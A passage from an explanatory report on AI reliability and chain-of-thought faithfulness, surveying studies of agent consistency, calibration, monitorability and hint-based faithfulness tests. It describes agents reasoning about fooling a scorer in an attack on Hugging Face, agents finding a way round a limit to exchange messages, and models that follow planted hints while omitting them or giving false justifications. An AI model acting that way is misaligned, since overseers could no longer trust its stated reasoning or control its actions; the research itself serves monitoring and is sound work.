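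The cause begins with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For a computer that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Chips do many calculations at once and can add up the results in whatever order they finish, but a typical pass through a model rarely contains an addition of that kind. Many engineers had thought such additions explained why the order varied. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found Thinking Machines' case against this explanation convincing.

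The same prompt can produce different answers mainly because the server's load varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger. This can change the computed probabilities slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change can alter which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. A patient's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

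Thinking Machines fixed this with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, after which all 1,000 runs matched. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reports that full determinism adds about 34% overhead. A hospital could probably accept that for triage, and determinism would let investigators replay a bad decision exactly.

Determinism helps much less with prediction. A hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, is fully deterministic, but if someone changes one comma in the file, nobody can predict the new fingerprint without running the function. Language models are far less sensitive to small changes, but no two patients have identical notes, so a doctor needs to know how the model treats similar notes. Determinism can also hide a problem. If the hospital made its erratic system deterministic, rerunning it on the same note would always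 give the same answer, right or wrong, but a slightly different note could still change that answer.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also tried five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of the data and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%.

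To measure repeatability, they took the share p of runs that succeeded on each task and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

With enough runs, the consistent triage system would score 1 and the erratic one would score (0.8)² = 0.64. A system that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0. All the models scored low, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task.

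To measure stability, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions by its accuracy on the originals. Some models did much worse after a rewording such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", although most handled tool failures well. The ratio can miss instability, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks both before and after the rewording gets a perfect score even if it now fails on entirely different tasks. Predicting individual cases would require knowing how many outcomes changed.

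After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. The calibration score sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates:

1 − Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer gets a perfect calibration score of 1. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. A second measure, discrimination, is the chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure. This agent would score only 0.5. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. A hospital that wants to send doubtful cases to a doctor needs discrimination, so better calibration may help it less than expected.

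The overall predictability score combines the two using the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome (the Brier score). The agent that always reports 90% would get 0.91 out of 1, so a high score may mostly reflect high accuracy. The score also depends on the agent's own confidence, not on what people expect.

A language model judged the severity of failures on τ-bench. It gave each broken rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on how harmful it was, and the safety score is:

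1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those violations)

An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation in 4% both get a safety score of 0.99. For core decisions, the agent with the grave violations is clearly worse. Rabanser and colleagues warn that averages hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. In their tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

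Overall, reliability has lagged well behind accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also improved less than their accuracy. Almost every agent's predictability and safety scores rose once the researchers removed the flawed airline tasks, so some of the apparent unreliability comes from faulty tests. The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.5, and the company has since released GPT-6, so the gap may have changed.

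### Errors in long reasoning

Repeatability seems to matter more as tasks get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a part that stays the same from run to run and a part that varies:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the erratic triage system averages 0.9 for every patient. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90%. The consistent system makes just as many mistakes, but its error-incoherence is zero because it always gives the same answer for the same patient.

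The experiments covered science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples for each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions also take longer, which might explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues compared different runs on the same question. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

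Larger models did not reliably fix this. Within the Qwen3 family, they were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend is noisy. Averaging several answers worked better. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Taking a majority of five triage runs is the same remedy. Hägele and colleagues note that it is usually impractical for an agent acting in the real world.

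Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would make individual failures hard to foresee, but thousands of copies of a model would be unlikely to make the same mistake at once. However, they tested models from 2025, mostly on tasks with clear right answers. They worry that consistent errors would come to dominate where developers train a model towards a badly specified objective. The attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents reasoned mostly about how to fool a scorer, may be an example.

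### Failures where people expect them

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known study of whether AI fails where people expect. It tested three families of models (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on tasks such as adding numbers, rearranging letters and answering questions about geography and science. The models failed more often on questions that people considered harder, but even on the easiest questions people could not count on them to be right. Early models often avoided answering, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, and people checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes.

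These models are long out of date, and a current one would get far more of the questions right. People may still misjudge where it fails, because they generalise from what they have seen it do. Someone who watches a model solve a difficult equation will probably trust it to count the patients on a list. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 tasks. They found that when the stakes are high, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because its strengths encourage people to rely on it where it is weak.

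Researchers later tried to replace these guesses with forecasts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales for the knowledge and abilities it demands. They estimate how a model's success depends on those demands, then use a new question's ratings to predict whether the model will succeed on it. On 15 models and 63 tasks, this worked better than predictors that used only the text of the question, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. People can also read the ratings to see why a forecast is low.

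A hospital could use such forecasts to decide which patients to keep away from a model. But the forecasts can reflect only what the scales measure. The psychiatric history that swayed models in the UT Southwestern experiment does little to make a case more difficult, so a forecast based on difficulty would probably miss its effect.

### A fixed format is not a predictable judgement

The decision models that companies began selling in late 2026 offer a narrower kind of predictability. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev lists three kinds of question: which option to choose from a list, how to score something on a rubric, and how likely a statement is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a similar product for questions with "bounded answers", and Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* offers another. In an example from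 *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI's model answers the question of whether a picture of two pelicans contains any mammals with only a label and a probability of 0.0.

Almeida (2026), TypeSafe's founder, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the customer defines the possible outputs in advance, that Jev never returns the wrong type of answer and that it "can't hallucinate". The claim about types is easy to believe, since a program that can return only "admit" or "send home" can't return anything else. But "can't hallucinate" promises more than that, and an answer of the right type can still be wrong, such as "send home" for an asthmatic who needs intensive care. Rao calls the fixed format "determinism", and adds that decision models leave no traces or logs to show why they chose an answer.

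Almeida also states that Jev's probabilities are calibrated and that it gives similar answers to similar inputs. These claims do concern its judgement, and a hospital could test them on its own patients. They matter, as he explains, because nobody can automate a task with a model that is right 95% of the time but gives no sign of when it is wrong.

Calibration matters most when one error is much worse than the other. Suppose that sending home a patient who needs a bed is 20 times as bad as admitting one who doesn't. If p is the probability that the patient needs a bed, the hospital should admit whenever

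20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the true risk is 10% for patients to whom the model gives 3%, the hospital will send home people it should have admitted. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, have noticed people leaving the threshold at its default of 50% without checking whether it suits their task.

The makers do not present these products as replacements for careful thought. TypeSafe AI recommends "gut-check" questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds. It advises customers to split anything harder into separate questions and combine the answers in their own code. A hospital could ask whether the patient is confused, whether she is short of breath and whether she has had a recent operation, then add up points as 2HELPS2B does. Staff could read the formula and check each answer against the patient,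 but they could not check how the model arrived at it.

Snowflake and Box, a software company and OpenAI customer, both suggest sending low-confidence answers to a person. Box found OpenAI's product about five times faster than the standard interface and equally accurate on 30 insurance certificates, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Even a perfect result on 30 cases would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

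Known weaknesses make a system easier to predict. According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), TypeSafe's documentation warns that Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. A hospital that knows this can use ordinary software to calculate the number of days since an operation. Uneven ability is harder to plan for when nobody has mapped it. TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, which announces experimental features such as image input, says they have "way too much jaggedness" for the company to vouch for them in production.

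### Systems more capable than their users

People can sometimes predict the result of a system's decisions without predicting each decision. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said he could predict that Garry Kasparov would win a chess game without being able to predict his moves. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as it does. Requiring every decision to be predictable would therefore seem to rule out any system that decides better than people, at least in the cases where it is better.

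The objection applies to a system that outperforms people only when they could not work out its answer even with its weights in front of them, as with a large language model. It does not apply to 2HELPS2B, because a doctor can work out the score in advance, even though it took thousands of recordings to find out how many points each item should carry.

The usual reply is that people can predict the outcome without predicting the moves. This works for Kasparov because everyone knows what he is trying to do and how good he is at it. A long record of triage decisions could show that a model is good at keeping patients alive in the conditions where the hospital tested it. The record is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it could fool a scorer without helping the patient. Rabanser and colleagues caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its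 users did not intend, and in that case greater ability makes the outcome worse. Predicting that fewer patients will die also doesn't predict what will happen to any one patient, so it falls short of the case-by-case predictability that the strong version requires.

Another reply is that people can predict what a system will not do if something simpler than the system enforces the limit, like the program that rejects chemotherapy doses above a maximum. But the limit has to hold even if the system is good at getting around it, as OpenAI's agents were when they found a way to exchange messages.

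Limits are also less useful when they can't rule out a dangerous choice without also ruling out correct ones. A cap can exclude the worst doses and leave a safe range to choose from. A system that either admits patients or sends them home has no such range, because each choice is right for some patients, and sending the wrong patient home can be fatal. The hospital could guarantee that the system never wrongly sends anyone home only by removing that option, as the health insurer did with refusals.

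## What makes a chain of thought a faithful account

A hospital that wants to let a language model make decisions where a mistake could harm patients needs another safeguard, and the obvious candidate is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. Suppose a model sends a man with chest pain home because of two facts in his record, a normal oxygen reading and a note about his psychiatric history. Researchers judge the chain of thought behind such an answer by at least four standards.

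- Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. The oxygen reading would be a faithful reason. The man's steady heart rate, which made no difference, would not.
- Completeness is the degree to which the text mentions every factor that mattered. A complete text would include the psychiatric history.
- Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, whether or not it is faithful.
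- Monitorability is how well an observer can infer properties of the model's behaviour from what it reveals. It depends on the observer and on the question, such as whether the man's psychiatric history counted against him.

A text can meet one of these standards and fail another.

| The text has | It lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Completeness | "His oxygen is normal, so he can go home" |
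| Legibility | Faithfulness | A clear paragraph about his steady heart rate |
| Completeness | Legibility | Both real reasons, in a private code |
| Monitorability | Faithfulness | "I have a hunch that this is anxiety", a false account of where the idea came from that still lets a reader guess |
| Completeness | Monitorability | Both real reasons, in a list of forty facts that all seem to count equally |
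| Legibility | Monitorability | Clear remarks about oxygen, when the reader wants to know about the psychiatric history |

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, the worst case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful.

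Legibility is the easiest of the four to measure. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. A chain of thought has full coverage if it contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same answer. Five models from 2025 averaged more than 95% of the maximum on both scores when they solved difficult problems. Coverage is not quite the same as completeness, because a model that recalled an answer and then wrote out a textbook derivation could get full marks even though it never used the derivation.

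Emmons and colleagues treat faithfulness separately because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, since tests based on different assumptions can give different results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on legibility, but define legibility differently and use different measures of faithfulness.

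### Changing the facts

One can also define a faithful account by how the answer responds when the facts change. If the text says a factor decided the answer, changing that factor should change the answer. Changing a factor the text does not mention should not. The first requirement catches false reasons and the second catches omissions. If the model's text about the man with chest pain names only his oxygen level, then a low reading should get him admitted, and deleting the psychiatric note should make no difference. If deleting the note gets him admitted, the text omitted a factor that affected the decision.

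Language models can answer differently from run to run, so researchers have to compare rates. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, take the share of runs that give a certain answer when a fact is in the record (p₁) and when it is not (p₀). The fact must have influenced at least this share of the runs that gave the answer:

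R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 60% of runs when the record includes the patient's sex and in 45% when it doesn't. Then sex influenced at least 15/60, or 25%, of the right answers. If sex appears as a reason in the chain of thought for only 5% of the right answers, it is missing from at least four-fifths of the cases where it influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on their measure by naming every fact as an influence. Such a model would fail the requirement that changing a named factor must change the answer.

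The definition fails when two reasons are each sufficient. If low oxygen and confusion would each be enough for the model to admit a patient, changing either one alone leaves the answer the same, so the definition rejects both reasons although both are real. One has to change them together to see their effect.

It also cannot distinguish between two methods that always give the same result. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum, but then described the digit-carrying method taught in schools. No choice of numbers would expose the false description, because both methods are correct for all of them. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue for similar reasons that tests based only on a model's outputs measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A hospital might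 not care which method a model uses if both give the same result for every patient, but it can't check every patient to confirm that they do.

### Text that the model needs

One view is that the chain of thought is part of the computation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. To solve a long problem, the person has to write down intermediate results.

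Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate how much a model can do between two words. Their measure is the longest sequence of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Operations that can run side by side count only once. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. In general, n numbers take log₂ n rounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the depth of one pass over a text of T tokens is at most:

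11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

The limit is 11,662 at the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens. That is only 140 more than for a text of 1,024 tokens, so a longer input hardly helps.

Some problems need more sequential steps than a model can perform in one pass. One example is computing a file's fingerprint, then the fingerprint of that fingerprint, and so on a million times. Nobody knows how to skip ahead, however many processors they have, so the model must write down intermediate results or fail. If widely believed conjectures hold, certain planning problems also can't be solved by any computation with few sequential steps.

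Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a related measure and found that depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years, though new designs could raise it greatly. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's present models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

The depth argument proves that the model must put information into the text, but not that a reader can get it out. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which a program calculates each number from all the earlier ones. The program needs the 14 to reach 42, but the written numbers do not show the formula. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract it again when reading, so that it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Korbak and colleagues base their expectation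 that people can read the text on how developers train models, not on the depth argument.

### Text that comes after the answer

On the rival view, the chain of thought rationalises an answer that the model had in effect settled on before it started writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped each chain of thought at many points and tried to find out the final answer in three ways: forcing the model to answer at once, predicting the answer from the model's activations with a small program called a probe, and having another language model read the text so far.

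On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the reader could infer the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues also measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of that model's writing was for show. Stopping once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy.

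A chain of thought is therefore better described as rationalisation when the model can answer from memory or immediately, and as computation when the problem has many dependent steps. The boundary shifts with model size, as the probe could generally find the answer earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues used this division in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) to explain why researchers had reached such different verdicts. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and his co-authors argued that the known failures came from tasks the models could do without written reasoning, where the text could be a rationalisation. On tasks too hard to solve that way, the models had to expose their reasoning, and monitors could use it. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish the necessity to think out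 loud from the propensity to do so. A propensity can still reveal misbehaviour, but a model may lose it and remain just as capable.

Bürger and colleagues found that this division is too simple. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to sort patient records into ten thyroid conditions. They kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without first writing out its reasoning, so the text could not be rationalising an answer the model had already reached. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and the text almost never gave it as a reason.

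Bürger and colleagues then took texts that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and added the sex to the record just before the answer. This had only about 7% of the full effect. The patient's sex therefore influenced the diagnosis mostly by changing what the model wrote, even though the text did not mention sex. They suspect that a factor reliably shows up in the text only when the model has to spend many words in a row on it. They tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

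### Whether an omission makes a text unfaithful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and the text discloses all the relevant causes. Researchers can test dependence by replacing a step with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that step.

They suspect that the way language models compute makes this standard hard to meet. A model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the result, recognise a row of the multiplication table and do the calculation, all at the same time. A step-by-step text can present only one of these routes. This redundancy would also explain why deleting a step often leaves the answer unchanged.

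Barez and colleagues worry about how people use chains of thought. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, as did 16 of the 42 medical papers. They would keep using chains of thought for communication but would not accept them as explanations without further checks.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of what is called unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. A short text leaves things out because it has to compress a computation spread across the whole model. They object to a common test in which researchers plant a hint in a question and count the chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text does not mention it.

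If omissions come from compression, asking the model again should sometimes produce a chain of thought that mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. More attempts barely helped the small models when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting. The 90% figure may be too high, because Zaman and Srivastava's own check found that nearly two-thirds of the mentions their automatic judge reported were false, and one false report in 16 attempts is enough to count as a success.

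Their other main experiment is stronger. They took texts that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that did not mention it, and attached them to the question without the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the influence that passes through the text is:

p(plain question, text written with the hint) − p(plain question, text written without it)

For the professor's hint, this was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three question sets. The chains of thought helped produce the answer, so they were not pure rationalisations.

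That is good evidence against the view that chains of thought have no effect on the answer, but it does not make them good explanations. If a chain of thought steers the model towards the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, it leaves out what a reader most needs to know. Barez and colleagues had already acknowledged that a chain of thought can affect the answer and still omit what mattered. A rejected loan applicant would also receive only one chain of thought, rather than the best of 16.

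### Informative without being faithful

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a tool the model uses, and examines whether an observer can learn enough by watching the model use it. METR gave models mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. In the 21,272 runs where the clue was too complicated to use without writing, only three chains of thought plausibly left out both the clue and the steps of working it out.

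METR counts a text as acceptable if it contains either the true source of the calculation or the calculation itself. For the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, and then add 7. This gives a false source but shows the whole calculation. A second model that read only the problem, the chain of thought and the answer detected the use of a clue 99.3% of the time. This second model did about as well when the clue was simple enough to use without writing out any reasoning.

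The detector also wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, it would flag about 390 runs in 10,000, of which only 10 would have used one. Cheating is also easier to spot in METR's set-up, because if a model solves a very hard problem without doing the mathematics, its chain of thought has an obvious gap. If a model sends a patient home because of a psychiatric note, its chain of thought may have no such gap, since many records contain respectable reasons for either choice.

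Even when a text hides nothing, readers may misjudge which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small Qwen3 models before and after each step of a mathematical solution and let them finish 50 times from each point. They defined the importance of a step as:

P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before the step)

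In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. One remark, about the problem set-up, changed nothing. The other, about the position of a point, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. In the smallest model's solutions, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points.

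Du and colleagues then had language models try to identify the important steps from the text alone. Even models trained for the task did badly on correct solutions. On the kinds of problem they had trained on, only 8% to 16% of the steps they rated in the top 0.5% were important, while the best possible score, given the noise in the measurements, was about 72%. On wrong solutions they reached 55% to 60%, close to the limit set by noise, perhaps because mistakes are easier to spot than insights.

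No people took part as readers, so human experts might do better. A step can also be logically necessary and still score zero if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence that the texts are false, but better evidence against letting a reader, human or machine, decide from the wording alone which of a model's stated reasons affected its answer.

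### What each argument for visibility needs

Specialists who check a model for another asthma rule before a hospital uses it need accounts that mention every factor the model used, across many patients, because a faithful account can still leave asthma out. The thyroid experiment suggests that chains of thought meet this need poorly, at least in small models.

A doctor who signs off on a decision needs legibility and coverage, but often does not need faithfulness. If she can check the text's argument against the patient, it does not matter whether the model reached its answer that way, just as it does not matter how a system found a proof. But unlike a proof, a sound argument for sending a patient home can omit a fact that outweighs it, so she still has to look at the record.

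Faithfulness matters most to a rejected applicant who contests the decision, since European law entitles her to know the principles the lender actually applied. The account can omit details, but it must include the main factors. If the lender rejected her because of her postcode, a true statement about her income would lead her to dispute the wrong thing.

Investigators need monitorability to answer particular questions, such as whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was wrong. The agents' texts could answer that even if they omitted a great deal. METR's results are most encouraging for this use, because planning a long attack is the kind of task for which a model has to write down its reasoning. They are less encouraging for harmful decisions that a model can make quickly, without writing out its reasoning.

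## Tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness and what they found

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a chain of thought is faithful. They can plant a hint in the question and check whether the text mentions it. They can delete or corrupt a step and check whether the answer changes. They can also try to read the answer from the model's internals before it appears in the text. The first two methods go back to 2023 papers by Miles Turpin and colleagues and by Tamera Lanham and colleagues.

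### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Researchers have since turned this into a standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
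3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, along with the answer. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the unauthorised-access hints, the figures were 41% and 19% respectively. Reasoning texts that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

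Some switches happen by chance, and nobody should expect a text to mention a hint that had no effect. Chen and colleagues adjust their score for this. Let n be the number of options, p the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and q the share on which it switches to some other option. If chance switches fall evenly across the options, then chance sends the model to the hinted option on q/(n − 2) of the questions. The share of switches that the hint caused is therefore

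α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the normalised score is

(share of switches where the text mentions the hint) / α

Suppose that on questions with four options, a model switches to the hinted option 30% of the time and to one of the other two options 10% of the time, an average of 5% each. Chance then probably explains 5 of the 30 percentage points, so α, the estimated share of switches to the hinted option that are due to the hint, is 25/30, or 0.83. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 20% of the switches to the hinted option, the normalised score is 0.20 / 0.83 = 24%. The correction works only on totals, because nobody can tell which individual switches were due to chance.

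A low score is good evidence that chains of thought omit things that matter, because the researchers know what they planted and can see that it changed the answers. (Zaman and Srivastava would call many of these omissions incompleteness, not unfaithfulness.) A high score is weaker evidence that chains of thought are complete, because a model that always mentions a professor's opinion might still never mention a patient's psychiatric history. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, so the results may not apply to tasks that require one.

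### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted option after a hint written in words. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer.

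Young found that models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation. The newer model scored higher in both families where Young could compare an older model with a newer one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests the scores differ because the new hints were more explicit and the judge used a broader standard, and that the model may also have changed.

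The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a stolen answer key in 79.4%. Young attributes this to training that encourages models to flag ethical violations. However, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found the opposite order on one dataset, where models acknowledged leaked answers only 1–3% of the time and a user's opinion 17–47% of the time. Young's stolen-answer hint also told the model to use the information, which makes the hint harder to leave unmentioned. The general type of an influence therefore does not reliably predict whether a model will mention it, so a hospital worried about the influence of psychiatric labels would have to test those labels specifically.

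### What the final answer leaves out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models gave the hinted wrong answer. A program searched the models' working and their final answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". These words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the working in 55.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%.

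OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Many of those answers were a single letter, so the difference does not by itself show concealment.

Answers that gave a false justification are more worrying. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's working included the point that high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, which supported one option, but the model chose another because of the hint. The justification in its answer was that diabetics produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. This mechanism appeared nowhere in the working. A doctor who read only the answer would have found a plausible medical argument that played no part in the choice.

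The size of the gap is uncertain because a long text can contain the search words by accident. One of the words for the hint about an earlier answer was "consistent", which is common in any reasoning. The program found a match in the reasoning but not in the answer in 72.2% of the cases with this hint. Claude Sonnet 4 classified only 35.5% of almost the same cases as acknowledging the hint at all.

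An organisation that stores only a model's final answers discards most of the evidence of what influenced them. A rejected applicant who receives only the final answer may get a reason that played no part in the decision.

### Noticing a hint and using it

Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models for *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* and concluded that models notice hints and choose not to report them. In 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time. When Mehta told the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, it mentioned the hint 21.8% of the time, a small increase that could be due to chance.

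These results do not fully support the conclusion. The 20.7% figure includes every trial, even those where the model did not use the hint. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, without mentioning a tag that marked a different option as verified. Its reasoning left out nothing that had determined the answer. The original question was also still in the conversation when Mehta asked about hints, so a yes does not show that the model had detected the hint when it first answered. Mehta accepts that the follow-up question may have prompted the yes.

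In 382 of the main experiment's 5,788 trials, the model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta classifies 317 of these as cases where the model gave a denial when asked. Yet only about 33 follow-up answers in the whole experiment denied noticing a hint. The two figures are consistent only if most of the 317 denials were about being influenced by the hint rather than noticing it. In that case, direct questioning mostly failed to reveal hidden influence.

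Mehta also tested the effect of telling models to look for hints and report them. Models given this instruction reported a hint in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. In a separate comparison, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of wrong hints that models followed from 29.5% to 53.2%. A list of influences that a model produces on request may therefore contain false entries, and producing it can make the decision worse.

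### Who decides whether a text acknowledges the hint

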